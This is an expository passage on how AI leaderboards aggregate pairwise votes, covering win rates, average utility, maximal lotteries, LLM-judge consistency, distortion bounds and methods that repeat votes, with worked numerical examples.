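Closely matching the observed win rates is the right goal for predicting votes, but it isn't enough to identify the model with the highest average utility. In the 20–80 population, the fit predicts B's 59 percent win rate exactly, so it would pass any test on new votes from the same population. Yet switching everyone from A to B would reduce average utility by 0.2.

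A fit can also rank the models correctly by average utility even if it predicts votes imperfectly. If users' deviations from the average are independent and follow the same normal distribution for every model, Thurstone's formula describes the votes and Bradley–Terry is slightly wrong. Its scores still rank the models correctly as long as both models in each pair come from the same pool.

Reward models trained on mixed standards show a similar gap between predicting votes and judging responses well. Siththaranjan and colleagues used Anthropic's preference dataset, in which people judged half of the comparisons by helpfulness and half by harmlessness. A reward model trained on the combined data doesn't receive the standard used for each judgement. They trained one reward model on each half and one on both, then gave all three pairs of responses, one safe and one harmful, to *jailbreaks*, which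 are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers.

| Training data | Agreement with new helpfulness judgements | Harmful response scored higher |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 72.6% | 52.4% |
| Harmlessness | 49.5% | 3.7% |
| Both | 68.2% | 25.1% |

The reward model trained on both halves predicted helpfulness judgements almost as well as the one trained only on helpfulness, but it preferred the harmful response a quarter of the time. Siththaranjan and colleagues attribute this to how average win rates combine the two standards. Their explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate it, because a reward model that averaged the utilities from the two standards could also have preferred some harmful responses. To separate the explanations, researchers would need people to rate how helpful and how harmful each response is, as well as choose which of two responses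 they prefer.

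## Ranking objectives and the winners they choose

If a site draws both models in each pair from the same pool, Bradley–Terry scores rank the models by average win rate. Average win rate is only one way to define the best model, and when users disagree, other objectives can give different winners for the same population of users.

### Objectives and the decisions they suit

*Average utility*, which economists also call utilitarian welfare, is a model's utility averaged over all users and prompts. It suits choosing one model for everyone when the aim is to maximize total benefit.

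*Average win rate* is the chance that a random user prefers a model's response to a random opponent's. Suppose an employer assigned models to its staff at random and now wants to move everyone to one model. The new model's average win rate is the share of prompts on which staff would prefer its response to their old model's. If staff had chosen their old models themselves, the average win rate would overstate this share, because many would already have a model that suits them.

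*Win rate against a fixed baseline* compares every model with the same opponent. This is the right comparison for deciding whether to replace a model already in use. It also needs fewer votes, because each new model has only one opponent.

*Pairwise majority* depends only on which model in each pair wins more than half the votes. A Condorcet winner suits a committee that decides by majority vote, because no proposed replacement could defeat it. Copeland's rule turns majority results into a full ranking by counting how many opponents each model beats. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) points out that adding or removing other models cannot change the majority result between two models, but it can change their order by average win rate. Copeland's counts also depend on which models are included.

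*Menu share* suits a forecast of demand when all the models are available at the same price.

A *maximal lottery* gives each model a probability of selection instead of a rank. It is useful when no model beats all the others and a company can offer several at once.

The choice of voting rule can change which model wins on real results. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) applied several rules to HELM, a collection of tests for language models, treating each test as a voter. Ranked pairs, which always selects a Condorcet winner if there is one, put OpenAI's text-davinci-002 first, as did a method that applies maximal lotteries repeatedly. Plurality, which counts how many tests each model wins outright, put the much smaller text-ada-001 first. That model and one other each came top on only two tests, so a few results decided the plurality ranking.

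### When the objectives agree

If all users share one set of logit scores, every ranking objective gives the same order. To prove this, take any two models A and B with utilities a > b.

- **Average utility.** Everyone has the same utilities, so the averages are simply a and b, and A ranks higher.
- **Fixed baseline.** Against a baseline with utility c, A wins with probability σ(a − c) and B with probability σ(b − c). The logistic function σ always increases, so A's win rate is higher. (A baseline counts as winning half its votes against itself.)
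- **Average win rate.** By the same inequality, A does better than B against every third model. A also wins more than half of its direct contests with B, while B wins less than half. If all opponents count equally, A's average is therefore higher.
- **Pairwise majority.** A model beats exactly those models that have lower utility. A beats B and everything that B beats, so A has the higher Copeland count.
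- **Menu share.** The shares of A and B are exp(a) and exp(b) divided by the same total, so A's share is larger.

The model with the highest utility is also the Condorcet winner, so a maximal lottery selects it with certainty.

The proof also works without the full Bradley–Terry assumption, as long as all users rank the models in the same order, even if their utilities differ. Each inequality above then holds for every user, so it also holds for the population. Pooled votes from such users may fit Bradley–Terry badly, because the gaps in utility between models vary from person to person, but every objective still gives the same ranking. The objectives can disagree only if users disagree about which of two models is better.

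### Three winners from one population

Here is an invented population with three groups of users. Each user votes by the logit formula with β = 1.

| Users | Utility of A | Utility of B | Utility of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 8 | 1 | 0 |
| 48% | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 32% | 1 | 2 | 0 |

The average utilities are

A: 0.20 × 8 + 0.48 × 0 + 0.32 × 1 = 1.92

B: 0.20 × 1 + 0.48 × 1 + 0.32 × 2 = 1.32

C: 0.20 × 0 + 0.48 × 2 + 0.32 × 0 = 0.96

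So A is best by this measure. For the win rates, we apply the logistic function to each group's utility gap and then average over the groups:

A beats B: 0.20σ(7) + 0.48σ(−1) + 0.32σ(−1) = 41.5%

A beats C: 0.20σ(8) + 0.48σ(−2) + 0.32σ(1) = 49.1%

B beats C: 0.20σ(1) + 0.48σ(−1) + 0.32σ(2) = 55.7%

B wins 58.5 percent of its votes against A and 55.7 percent against C, so it is the Condorcet winner, with an average win rate of 57.1 percent. C averages 47.6 percent and A averages 45.3 percent. Ranking the models by their win rate against a fixed baseline also gives the order B, C, A, whichever of the three is the baseline.

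For menu shares, each group's strengths are the exponentials of its utilities. In the 48 percent group the strengths are 1, 2.72 and 7.39, which add up to 11.11, so C gets 7.39 / 11.11, or 66.5 percent, of that group's choices.

| Users | Share of A | Share of B | Share of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 99.9% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| 48% | 9.0% | 24.5% | 66.5% |
| 32% | 24.5% | 66.5% | 9.0% |
| Everyone | 32.1% | 33.1% | 34.8% |

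C has the largest menu share, so each model wins on at least one objective.

| Objective | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average utility | 1.92 | 1.32 | 0.96 | A |
| Average win rate | 45% | 57% | 48% | B |
| Opponents beaten by a majority | 0 | 2 | 1 | B |
| Probability in the maximal lottery | 0% | 100% | 0% | B |
| Menu share | 32% | 33% | 35% | C |

A is very valuable to a fifth of users, which is enough to give it the highest average utility even though it loses to both B and C. B is a compromise that nobody ranks last. The largest group ranks C first, but everyone else ranks it last. If all three pairs are equally common, a Bradley–Terry fit puts B 44 rating points ahead of C and 55 ahead of A, so a leaderboard would place A last despite its average utility.

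C's lead in menu share is small, and releasing an exact copy of C would end it. The logit formula treats the copy as a new option with its own independent noise, which gives A 30 percent, B 27 percent and each version of C 22 percent. But users who cannot tell the copies apart would probably split C's 35 percent between them, leaving B in front. The copy would not affect the other models' average utilities or any majority result between them.

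As in the earlier 20–80 population, noisier votes make the objectives agree. If β falls to 0.1, they all rank the models in the order A, B, C.

### Majority cycles and maximal lotteries

Sometimes there is no Condorcet winner because model A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Whichever of the three is chosen, a majority prefers another. A maximal lottery picks a model at random, with probabilities set so that no rival would win more than half the votes, on average, against the model drawn.

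*Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (Khalaf, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines a model's *margin* over another as its win rate minus its loss rate, so a model that wins 80 percent of the votes has a margin of 0.6. The paper treats these margins as payoffs in a game between two players who each pick a model. A maximal lottery is the strategy, a set of probabilities for picking each model, with the best guaranteed average payoff. In a cycle of three models, each model's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two. Linear programming solves larger cases.

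The lottery always selects a Condorcet winner if there is one, but a Bradley–Terry fit does not always rank that model first, as in the earlier case with average utilities of 6, 2.8 and 2. If a developer releases an exact copy of a model, the copies share the original's probability and the other models keep theirs. This is an advantage on a leaderboard where companies release many similar versions.

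The lottery's weakness is that a small change in the population can greatly change the result. In an example from Khalaf and colleagues, English-speaking users prefer A to B, A to C and B to C, each by 80 percent to 20. Spanish-speaking users have the same preferences, except that they prefer C to A by the same margin. Among Spanish speakers alone, the lottery gives each model a probability of one third.

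Now suppose 49 percent of users speak English and 51 percent speak Spanish. C beats A by only 0.012, while A's margin over B and B's margin over C are both 0.6. The lottery gives A and C 49.5 percent each and B 1 percent. If English speakers rise to 51 percent, A narrowly beats C and becomes the Condorcet winner. A's probability jumps to 100 percent and C's drops to zero, although hardly anyone's preferences have changed.

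On Arena votes, the maximal lottery selected only Gemini 2.5 Pro, but Khalaf and colleagues found that the model did considerably worse in some languages. They propose maximizing the lowest win rate across the groups instead, and doing so spread the probability over four models.

Few people would want a website to choose their AI model at random, so the models with positive probability make more sense as a shortlist to offer users. The guarantee is weaker for this purpose because it applies to a randomly drawn model and does not ensure that each user will like something on the list.

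### Fixed baselines and AI judges

Leaderboards that use an AI model in place of human voters commonly rank systems by their win rate against a fixed baseline. AlpacaEval, for example, uses a judge model to compare each system's responses to 805 instructions with those of GPT-4-Turbo. If the judgements followed Bradley–Terry, the ranking would be the same for any baseline, but if they do not, it may change with the baseline.

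In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) tested two judges, GPT-4-Turbo and the weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo, for non-transitivity when comparing 20 AI models. A judge is *non-transitive* if, for instance, it prefers A to B and B to C but C to A. Judges may also favour whichever response comes first, so the researchers presented every pair in both orders and averaged the results.

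When judging four trios of models, GPT-4-Turbo gave non-transitive judgements on 4 to 8 percent of the instructions, most often when all three models were about equally good. GPT-3.5-Turbo did so on 21 to 23 percent, regardless of how similar the models were. The order of presentation affected at least one of GPT-3.5-Turbo's comparisons on more than 96 percent of the instructions. Some of GPT-4-Turbo's judgements were non-transitive even when the order made no difference to its preferences, so order effects were not the only cause. Asking the judge to reason step by step reduced its order bias but made non-transitive judgements more common.

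These inconsistencies mostly disappeared when the researchers averaged over all instructions, and they found no trio of models whose average preferences formed a cycle. But the choice of baseline still affected the rankings. GPT-4-Turbo, as judge, rated its own responses exactly as good as GPT-4o's, so the two models tied when GPT-4o was the baseline. When Claude 3 Opus was the baseline, GPT-4-Turbo ranked higher because it won 72 percent of its comparisons with Claude, while GPT-4o won 68 percent.

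Xu and colleagues used each of the 20 models in turn as the baseline. Only 20 percent of the models kept the same rank in all 20 lists, and on average 61 percent kept their rank between any two lists. This is a strict measure, because a single swap between neighbours changes two ranks. With 805 instructions, each win rate also has a margin of error of up to 3.5 percentage points, so a different set of instructions might have changed some ranks. Ranking by pairwise majority would have avoided the choice of baseline, since the average preferences contained no cycles.

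To fix this, the researchers compared every model with every other and fit Bradley–Terry scores. Because all pairs are equally common, this changes the objective from win rate against a baseline to average win rate. With an adjustment for response length, the full tournament raised Kendall's τ against Chatbot Arena's human ranking from 0.821 to 0.863, reducing the number of pairs in the wrong order from 17 to 13 out of 190. The length adjustment mattered much more. Without it, the baseline method put 35 pairs in the wrong order and the full tournament put 30.

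A full tournament requires many comparisons, so Xu and colleagues also tried matching each new model with opponents of similar strength. On a leaderboard of 20 models, this reduces the number of opponents from 19 to about 5. The correlation with Arena was almost as high as with the full tournament. However, when models meet different opponents, their scores need not follow average win rate.

*Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (2026) later supported the concern about baselines, finding that the choice of baseline matters as much as the choice of judge. Even if the judge follows Bradley–Terry perfectly, a baseline of middling strength makes it possible to tell models apart with fewer comparisons. Suppose two models have utilities of 0.5 and 0. Against a baseline with utility 0, they win 62 and 50 percent of the time. Against one with utility 4, they win only 2.9 and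 1.8 percent of the time, and telling them apart takes about eleven times as many comparisons.

However, consistency is not a reliable sign of a good judge. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) had AI judges compare texts that people had already rated. Larger judges generally gave fewer non-transitive judgements than smaller ones from the same family. But Gemma-3-4B was far less transitive than GPT-5.4-nano, and its agreement with the human ratings was not significantly worse. Some apparent violations of transitivity are also reasonable, because a judge may find A and B too close to call, and B and C too, yet see a clear difference between A and C.

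### Average utility and comparisons between people

Average utility is the only one of these objectives that fully accounts for how much each person gains or loses. In the three-winner example, replacing A with B gives 80 percent of users a gain of 1 and the other 20 percent a loss of 7. The change would win a majority vote, but it lowers average utility by 0.6. In the 1950s, the economist John Harsanyi defended average utility by arguing that someone who had to choose for society, with an equal chance of being any of its members, would choose the option with the highest average utility.

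The argument requires a common unit for different people's utilities, and votes do not provide one. Suppose that the 20 percent who like A have utilities of 2, 0.25 and 0 for A, B and C, but vote very consistently, with a β of 4. The product of β and utility is still 8, 1 and 0, so they cast the same votes and make the same choices from the full list. But the average utilities are now 0.72 for A, 1.17 for B and 0.96 for C, so A falls from first to last on this objective.

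Asking the same people to vote repeatedly would not solve this problem. Repeated votes on one pair show how likely a user is to prefer one model to the other, but the log-odds of that probability give the utility gap only in units of that user's own noise. Aiyer and Shao prove that, to rank models by average utility, the number of repeats needed for each user and task grows only with the logarithm of 1/Δ, where Δ is the smallest difference in average utility between any two models. However, the proof assumes that everyone has the same known β and that repeated votes are independent, whereas people may remember their previous answer.

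Gölz and colleagues likewise use one β for all users and restrict utilities to between 0 and 1. Some earlier voting research made the stronger assumption that each person's best option has a utility of 1 and their worst has 0. Rescaling the original utilities this way gives averages of 0.36 for A, 0.59 for B and 0.48 for C, so B wins. The rescaling gives everyone equal influence, but it also assumes that someone who finds all the models nearly identical has as much at stake as someone who depends on one of them.

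Users could also report how valuable a response was, although people may use a ten-point scale differently, and some would exaggerate to help their favourite. Researchers could measure how much time a response saves, or how much people would pay for it. Willingness to pay gives more weight to the rich, which would be a serious flaw in the Pell Grant example, where the poorer students have the most to gain.

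### The case for win rates

Win rates do not require anyone to decide whose preferences are stronger. Each vote counts once, so users cannot gain influence by claiming to care more. Predicted win rates are also easy to check against new votes, whereas an estimate of average utility could be badly wrong without any vote revealing it.

Win rates are still not neutral. Each vote counts equally, so people who vote more often have more influence. Consistent voters also move a win rate more than careless ones with the same utilities, because careless votes partly cancel out. Treating a large loss and a small one as equal is also a judgement about what matters, even if unstated.

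Win rates ignore how strongly people prefer one response to another, and how much this matters depends on the use. In everyday chat, most people probably lose little when they get their second-favourite response, so win rates are a reasonable guide. The problem is more serious when a few users have much more at stake than the rest, for example if only one model gives safe medical advice in their language. Before choosing a model for everyone, an organisation should look for such groups directly, because a high average win rate could easily hide them.

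A vote could measure average utility if people chose differently. Gölz and colleagues describe a model by Caragiannis and Procaccia in which each person's utilities add up to 1 and the person votes for an option with probability equal to their utility for it. The option's share of the votes then equals its average utility. Menu share differs because it depends on the exponentials of the utilities rather than the utilities themselves.

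### How developers respond to the objective

A ranking may also influence which models companies build. *Impacts of Aggregation on Model Diversity and Consumer Utility* (Donahue and Raghavan, 2026) studies developers who want users to choose their models as often as possible. The logit formula gives the probability that a user picks each model for a task, so the developers' objective is menu share averaged over tasks, which Donahue and Raghavan call "winrate".

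Suppose the only existing model has a value of 3 on coding and 1 on writing, and users do both equally often. A new developer can divide a total value of 4 between the two tasks. If it copies the existing model, it gets half of all choices, and users receive an average value of 2. If it builds a model with a value of 1 on coding and 3 on writing, it gets 12 percent of the coding choices and 88 percent of the writing choices, which is again half overall. But users receive an average value of 2.76, because they usually pick the better model for each task. A developer that maximizes menu share therefore has no reason to build the more useful model. Donahue and Raghavan show that in some cases developers gain menu share by making their models more alike.

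A popular model can also make users worse off. If users have one model with a value of 1 and a company adds another with a value of 0, they will choose the new one by mistake 27 percent of the time, and the average value they receive will fall from 1 to 0.73.

Donahue and Raghavan propose multiplying a model's share on each task by its value there. In the coding and writing example, this gives the new developer 1.00 for copying and 1.38 for specializing. The totals for all models add up to the average value that users receive, so each model's total is its part of that benefit. However, the value has to be measured, and Donahue and Raghavan suggest asking users for a rating from 1 to 10 or in stars. That brings back the problem of comparing different people's ratings.

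Raman, Fang and Chen (2026), in *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, consider developers who want a high average win rate against their rivals. Each developer divides its investment among capabilities such as coding and mathematics. Its payoff is

average of σ(own capability − rival's capability) over rivals and categories − cost of investment

where some categories may have more weight than others. The cost depends only on total investment, but developers may differ in how well they turn investment into capability. The analysis looks for an equilibrium, in which no developer could do better by changing only its own investment. To guarantee that one exists, the researchers assume that the returns on investment diminish quickly enough.

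If all developers are equally good at producing every capability, there is an equilibrium in which they build models with identical strengths. Different talents can lead them to specialize. In one example, there are two equally weighted categories, and each of two developers is strong in a different one. An investment of x produces a capability of log(1 + x) in a developer's strong category and a quarter of that in its weak one, and each unit of investment costs 1/18. In equilibrium, each developer invests 1 in its strong category and nothing in its weak one, and wins two thirds of the votes in the first and one third in the second. A small extra investment in the strong category would raise its overall win rate by 1/18 per unit, which equals the cost. In the weak category, the gain would be only 1/36 per unit, so neither developer benefits from investing there.

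Developers with different talents can still produce similar models. In another example, the two developers' investments work in very different ways, but their models have almost exactly the same relative strengths.

The researchers compared this theory with Arena's category scores from March 2024 to September 2026, using the 106 times that one of 12 developers replaced its best model. For every 10 points further the old model had trailed the best rival in a category, the new one typically improved by 4.8 more points there. Chance could explain part of this pattern, because a score that is too low today tends to rise next time. The estimate already corrects for this, and a separate test on raw votes suggested that chance alone would produce only about 1 point.

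Developers also kept some of their relative strengths and weaknesses. In 29 of 104 developer-category pairs, the developer was consistently stronger or consistently weaker than expected from its overall score. Cohere, for example, did relatively well in creative writing in every quarter, and Anthropic did relatively badly in the English category.

Meanwhile, the field became more crowded between July 2024 and September 2026. The gap between the leader and the tenth-ranked model fell by 53 percent, and the gap to the fiftieth by 66 percent. Raman and colleagues interpret this as convergence in performance. That is plausible, but the gaps would also shrink if voters judged less consistently or disagreed more about what they wanted. A longer list also puts neighbouring ranks closer together. However, the researchers found 2.4 times as many developers within 100 points of the leader, so the crowding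 is not due only to companies releasing many versions.

Usage data from OpenRouter, a service that gives software developers access to many AI models, provide a rough comparison with menu share. Models within 150 points of Arena's leader handled 70 percent of the text OpenRouter processed. Usage also spread across more models between January 2025 and August 2026, when the effective number of models, a count that gives more weight to heavily used ones, rose 2.4-fold. Developers consider price and speed as well as quality, and some let software choose the model, so usage doesn't directly measure utility.

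The theory simplifies competition by assuming that developers care about their win rate and not their rank. A company that gains much more publicity from first place than from second may have a stronger incentive to concentrate on whatever would win a close contest at the top. Raman and colleagues also do not claim that leaderboards caused the patterns they found. Developers could catch up in their weak areas because customers demand it or because useful techniques spread between companies.

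## How much average utility a win-rate ranking can lose

In the earlier 20–80 population, the model that won more votes had the lower average utility. Gölz and colleagues calculated how large this loss can be. For a given population, they divide the highest average utility of any model by the average utility of the model a rule picks. The rule's *distortion* is the highest value this ratio can approach across all populations. A rule with a distortion of 2 always picks a model with at least half the best available average utility, but in some populations its pick has barely more than half.

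In this framework, each user's utility for each model lies between 0 and 1. Users' tastes can differ in any way, but all users vote by the logit formula with the same β. The number of votes is unlimited, so the loss does not come from sampling error. β is the log-odds that a user votes for a response worth 1 over a response worth 0. If users pick the response worth 0 in 1 percent of such votes, β is ln 99, or about 4.6.

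Distortion is a ratio of average utilities, so it assumes that a utility of 0 means no value. Votes can't establish this zero point. Average utilities of 0.2 and 0.1 have a ratio of 2, but adding 0.5 to every utility would lower the ratio to about 1.17 without changing any votes.

### Two straight lines around the logistic curve

To connect win rates with average utility, Gölz and colleagues draw two lines through the midpoint of the logistic curve, where the utility gap is 0 and the chance of either vote is 1/2. The steeper line is the tangent, with slope S = β/4. The flatter line runs from the midpoint to the point on the curve where the gap is 1, with slope F = σ(β) − 1/2. At β = 5, the slopes are 1.25 and 0.493.

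If a user prefers A to B, the chance of a vote for A exceeds 1/2 by at most S times the gap. If the user prefers B, the chance falls short of 1/2 by at least F times the gap. Since utilities are never negative, one inequality covers both cases:

chance of a vote for A − 1/2 ≤ S × (utility of A) − F × (utility of B)

The right side is linear, so the inequality still holds after averaging over all users. If a and b are the average utilities of A and B,

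win rate of A over B − 1/2 ≤ Sa − Fb

Swapping the two models gives a lower bound of Fa − Sb.

Now suppose A wins at least half its votes against B. The left side is then zero or more, so b is at most S/F times a. This ratio, K, is

K = S/F = (β/2)(1 + e^−β)/(1 − e^−β)

At β = 5, K is about 2.5, so a model that loses to A may have a higher average utility than A, but at most about 2.5 times as high.

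### The bound for average win rate

The model with the highest average win rate might lose head-to-head against the best model, so the proof has to compare the two through their results against other opponents. Suppose the site draws both models in each pair from the same pool. Let w be the average utility of the top-ranked model, m the average utility of the best model, and g the average utility across the pool, weighted by how common each model is.

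1. Averaging the upper bound over all opponents shows that the top-ranked model's average win rate is at most 1/2 + Sw − Fg.
2. Every win is another model's loss, so the average win rates in the pool average 1/2, and the highest is at least 1/2. It follows that g is at most Kw.
3. By the lower bound, the best model's average win rate is at least 1/2 + Fm − Sg.
4. The top-ranked model has at least as high an average win rate as the best model, so Fm ≤ Sw + (S − F)g. Replacing g with its maximum, Kw, gives Fm ≤ SKw, or m ≤ K²w.

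The distortion of average win rate is therefore at most K², or about 6.4 at β = 5. A maximal lottery does better because no model, not even the best one, wins more than half its votes against a model drawn at random from the lottery. The argument for two models then applies and gives a distortion of K.

Gölz and colleagues also constructed populations in which average win rate does worse than K. The table's last column gives the range their results leave open.

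| β | Votes for a response worth 0 over one worth 1 | Distortion of maximal lotteries | Distortion of average win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 1.08 | 1.12 to 1.17 |
| 2 | 12% | 1.31 | 1.45 to 1.72 |
| 5 | 0.7% | 2.53 | 3.48 to 6.42 |
| 10 | 0.005% | 5.00 | 8.03 to 25.0 |

Noisy voting improves the guarantees because the share of inconsistent votes carries some information about how strong people's preferences are. If everyone always votes for the response they prefer, Borda's distortion has no upper limit, as Procaccia and Rosenschein proved in 2006.

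The bound covers only the model in first place. In the earlier example where A had more than six times B's average utility but a lower score, C ranked first and was also the best model. Someone who could not afford C and took the next model on the list would get B instead of A. A similar problem arises in training, because developers limit how far a chatbot may move from its original behaviour, which can prevent it from giving the best response. Gölz and colleagues prove that the distortion of training on Bradley–Terry scores can then grow exponentially with β. Nash learning from human feedback, a training method that applies the maximal lottery within the same limits, still has a distortion of K.

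### A minority that single votes cannot reveal

No rule can guarantee a distortion below K if each user votes only once. Gölz and colleagues proved this by constructing a population whose votes contain no information about which model is best.

Suppose β is 5. For 2.5 percent of users, model A has a utility of 1 and every other model has 0. For everyone else, A has 0 and every other model has 0.01. The minority nearly always votes for A, and the majority votes against it slightly more than half the time, so A wins almost exactly half its votes against every other model. The other models also split their votes evenly with one another, because each user values them all equally.

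A has an average utility of about 0.025, compared with 0.010 for the others, a ratio of 2.5. But every vote is like a fair coin toss, and the votes would look the same if any other model had A's role. Statisticians say the best model is not *identifiable*, meaning that different answers would produce the same data. With 100 models, a rule can do no better than guess, with a 1 percent chance of being right. As the number of models grows and the majority's preference weakens, the ratio approaches K.

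Pairs of votes from the same user could distinguish A from the other models. If a user compares A with two different models and votes independently each time, A wins both contests 25.6 percent of the time. Any other model would win both 25 percent of the time if neither opponent was A. Detecting this difference would take a lot of data and a rule that uses information about which votes came from the same person.

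Most familiar voting rules would still fail. Gölz and colleagues raise the majority's utility for the other models very slightly, so that A narrowly loses to every one of them. Average win rate and maximal lotteries both meet the sensible-looking requirement that a model losing to every other should have at most an average chance of winning. But A has the highest average utility here, so any rule that meets this requirement has a distortion of at least K, however many votes each person casts.

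### Uneven pairings

If some pairs meet much more often than others, Bradley–Terry scores can do worse than the K² bound, because they may no longer follow average win rates. Gölz and colleagues prove that the loss then has no upper limit for any β. Their proof uses a chain of models and three equally large groups of users. Each new model is worth nothing to the group that liked the previous one most and somewhat more to the other two groups. The first four models at β = 5 are as follows.

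| Model | First group | Second group | Third group | Average utility | Win rate over previous model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.333 | – |
| B | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.325 | 50.9% |
| C | 0.21 | 0 | 0.70 | 0.305 | 52.3% |
| D | 0.51 | 0.29 | 0 | 0.265 | 55.0% |

In the chain from A to D, each model beats the one before it but has lower average utility. If nearly all votes are between neighbours, scores rise along the chain and D ranks first. A would win 56 percent of direct votes against D, but the site collects almost none. As the chain gets longer, the average utility of the top-ranked model falls towards zero.

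Arena is far from this extreme because it compares each model with many others. A maximal lottery keeps its bound of K for any mix of pairs, but it requires a reliable win rate for every pair, and Arena doesn't have one for pairs it never compared.

### Worst cases and actual leaderboards

These bounds hold for every population, including one where everybody agrees and the loss is zero, so they do not estimate how much average utility Arena's ranking actually loses. Finding that loss would require knowing people's utilities.

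The worst cases also involve unusual populations. In the example with the hidden minority, nearly everyone is almost indifferent, and picking the wrong model lowers average utility by only 0.015 on a scale from 0 to 1. The loss can be larger when the ratio is smaller. If the majority's utility for the other models is 0.3 instead of 0.01, a minority of 39 percent balances the votes. The ratio then falls to 2.1, but the loss rises to 0.21.

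Another difficulty is that β has to be high enough to cover any user's strongest preference, so a few people with extreme tastes raise the bound even if everyone else has mild ones.

A rule with a better worst case can still do worse on a particular population. Suppose 60 percent of users have utilities of 0.5, 0.45 and 0.4 for A, B and C, the other 40 percent have 0, 1 and 0.5, and everyone always votes for the system that gives them higher utility. A beats both rivals, so a maximal lottery picks A, whose average utility is 0.30. If all pairs are compared equally often, the system with the highest average win rate is B, whose average utility is 0.67. Gölz and colleagues leave open whether maximal lotteries or Copeland's rule would give a more accurate leaderboard.

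### Repeating the same comparison

One way to overcome the limit on single votes is to have each user compare the same two models on the same task several times. Aiyer and Shao calculated how many repeats it takes to rank models by average utility, assuming a single known β and utilities between 0 and 1. Arena's January 2024 data would not be enough, because it has fewer than three votes per user on average.

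The obvious method estimates each user's utility gap as the log-odds of their own votes divided by β, then averages over users. A user who votes for A three times out of four has log-odds of ln 3, or about 1.10, but a user who votes for A all four times has infinite log-odds. The constrained estimate therefore limits each user's estimated gap to between −1 and 1, because utilities lie between 0 and 1.

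This limit biases the average downward. If a user's true gap is 1, chance can push the estimate below 1 but never above it. The bias shrinks only with the square root of the number of repeats. For a user with a true gap of 0.5, errors in both directions mostly cancel, and the bias shrinks much faster.

In a population adapted from Aiyer and Shao's proof, 34 percent of users prefer A by 1, 66 percent prefer B by 0.5, and β is 1. A's lead in average utility is 0.34 − 0.33 = 0.01. With four repeats per user, the constrained estimate averages 0.64 instead of 1 in the first group and −0.36 instead of −0.5 in the second. A's estimated average lead is therefore about −0.02, which puts B first. Asking more people would not correct the order, but roughly a thousand repeats per person would. In general, the number of repeats this method needs grows with 1/Δ², where Δ is the smallest difference in average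 utility between two models.

### The harmonic correction

A better estimate starts from a formula for the log-odds. If a user votes for A with probability p, then

ln(p/(1 − p)) = (p − (1 − p)) + (p² − (1 − p)²)/2 + (p³ − (1 − p)³)/3 + …

Here p² is the chance that A wins two votes in a row, p³ the chance that it wins three, and so on. Four repeats give unbiased estimates of the first four terms, based on how often such runs occur.

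Suppose A wins three of the four votes. The order in which the wins came carries no information, so one can average over all possible orders. A wins the first vote in 3/4 of them, the first two in 1/2, and the first three in 1/4. B wins the first vote in 1/4 of them and never wins the first two. The estimate is therefore

(3/4 − 1/4) + (1/2)/2 + (1/4)/3 = 0.83

This always equals the difference between two harmonic numbers, where Hₙ = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n. For three wins and one loss, it is H₃ − H₁ = 11/6 − 1 ≈ 0.83. Dividing by β gives the utility gap.

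| Votes for A out of 4 | Log-odds | Constrained estimate at β = 1 | Harmonic estimate at β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | infinite | 1 | 2.08 |
| 3 | 1.10 | 1 | 0.83 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The results for one and zero votes are the same with a minus sign. No utility gap can be as large as 2.08, but this estimate offsets others that are too low, so the average over many users is nearly right.

The only remaining bias comes from the terms the estimate omits, and it shrinks exponentially with the number of repeats. In the population above, six repeats are enough to put A first, given enough users. According to Aiyer and Shao's formula, 28 repeats are enough for any population with β = 1 and differences of at least 0.01, and 36 for differences of at least 0.001. This slow increase is the logarithmic growth mentioned earlier. Aiyer and Shao also tried recalibrating the constrained estimates, which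 gives the same growth.

No method can avoid this growth. With one vote per user, the data determine only the average of p over users. With two votes they also determine the average of p², and with d votes the averages of all powers up to p^d. Aiyer and Shao prove that two populations can agree on all of these averages yet have opposite rankings by average utility.

However, the proof treats β as fixed, and the harmonic method needs many repeats when people vote consistently. At β = 5, the formula gives about 1,600 repeats to handle differences of 0.01. That many are sufficient but not necessary, though even the 20–80 population, which has β = 5 on this scale, would need about 40 votes per user. The lower bound on the number of repeats rises much more slowly with β, so a method that needs fewer repeats may exist.

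### Randomised stopping

Most users do not need to vote that often. Aiyer and Shao's last method draws a random number of repeats for each user and gives more weight to the later terms of the formula to make up for users who stopped earlier. The chance that a user votes at least k times is ρ^(k−1)/k, where ρ is between σ(β) and 1.

With β = 1 and ρ = 0.8, 60 percent of users vote only once, and users cast about two votes on average. A single vote for A counts as 1. Two votes for A out of two count as 1 + 1.25 = 2.25, because only 40 percent of users cast a second vote. One vote for each model counts as 0.

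The maximum number of votes still grows with the logarithm of 1/Δ, but the average stays below a limit that depends on β but not on Δ. At β = 5, ρ has to be above 0.993, and with ρ = 0.995 the average can reach about five votes. The number of users needed also grows in proportion to 1/Δ², so detecting small differences still takes many users.

### Simulations with Arena data

Aiyer and Shao tested the methods on simulated votes. In one experiment with five imaginary models, they reduced the smallest difference in average utility from 0.06 to 0.002. With randomised stopping, the average number of votes per user stayed between 1 and 2.24, but the constrained estimate needed many more repeats as the difference shrank.

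For a more realistic test, they took a public dataset of about 140,000 Arena votes, sorted the prompts into 30 clusters and fit Bradley–Terry scores in each. They used the scores of five AI models as utilities, and the smallest gap between any two models' average utilities was 0.005. They then gradually shifted the mix of prompts from the actual mix to one designed to mislead the constrained estimate, without changing any model's average utility. The constrained estimate needed many more repeats on the harder mixes, while the other three methods were largely unaffected.

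The experiment confirms that the corrections work when their assumptions hold. It provides little evidence about how people would respond to repeated questions, because the computer generated independent votes with the right β. Treating each cluster's scores as utilities also ignores disagreement between users within a cluster.

### Memory and differences in noise

If all users remember their first answer and repeat it, A wins either all of a user's votes or none. With four repeats, the harmonic estimate for each user is either 2.08 or −2.08, and the average depends only on the share of users who chose A the first time. The method therefore ranks the two models by win rate, as it would with one vote per user.

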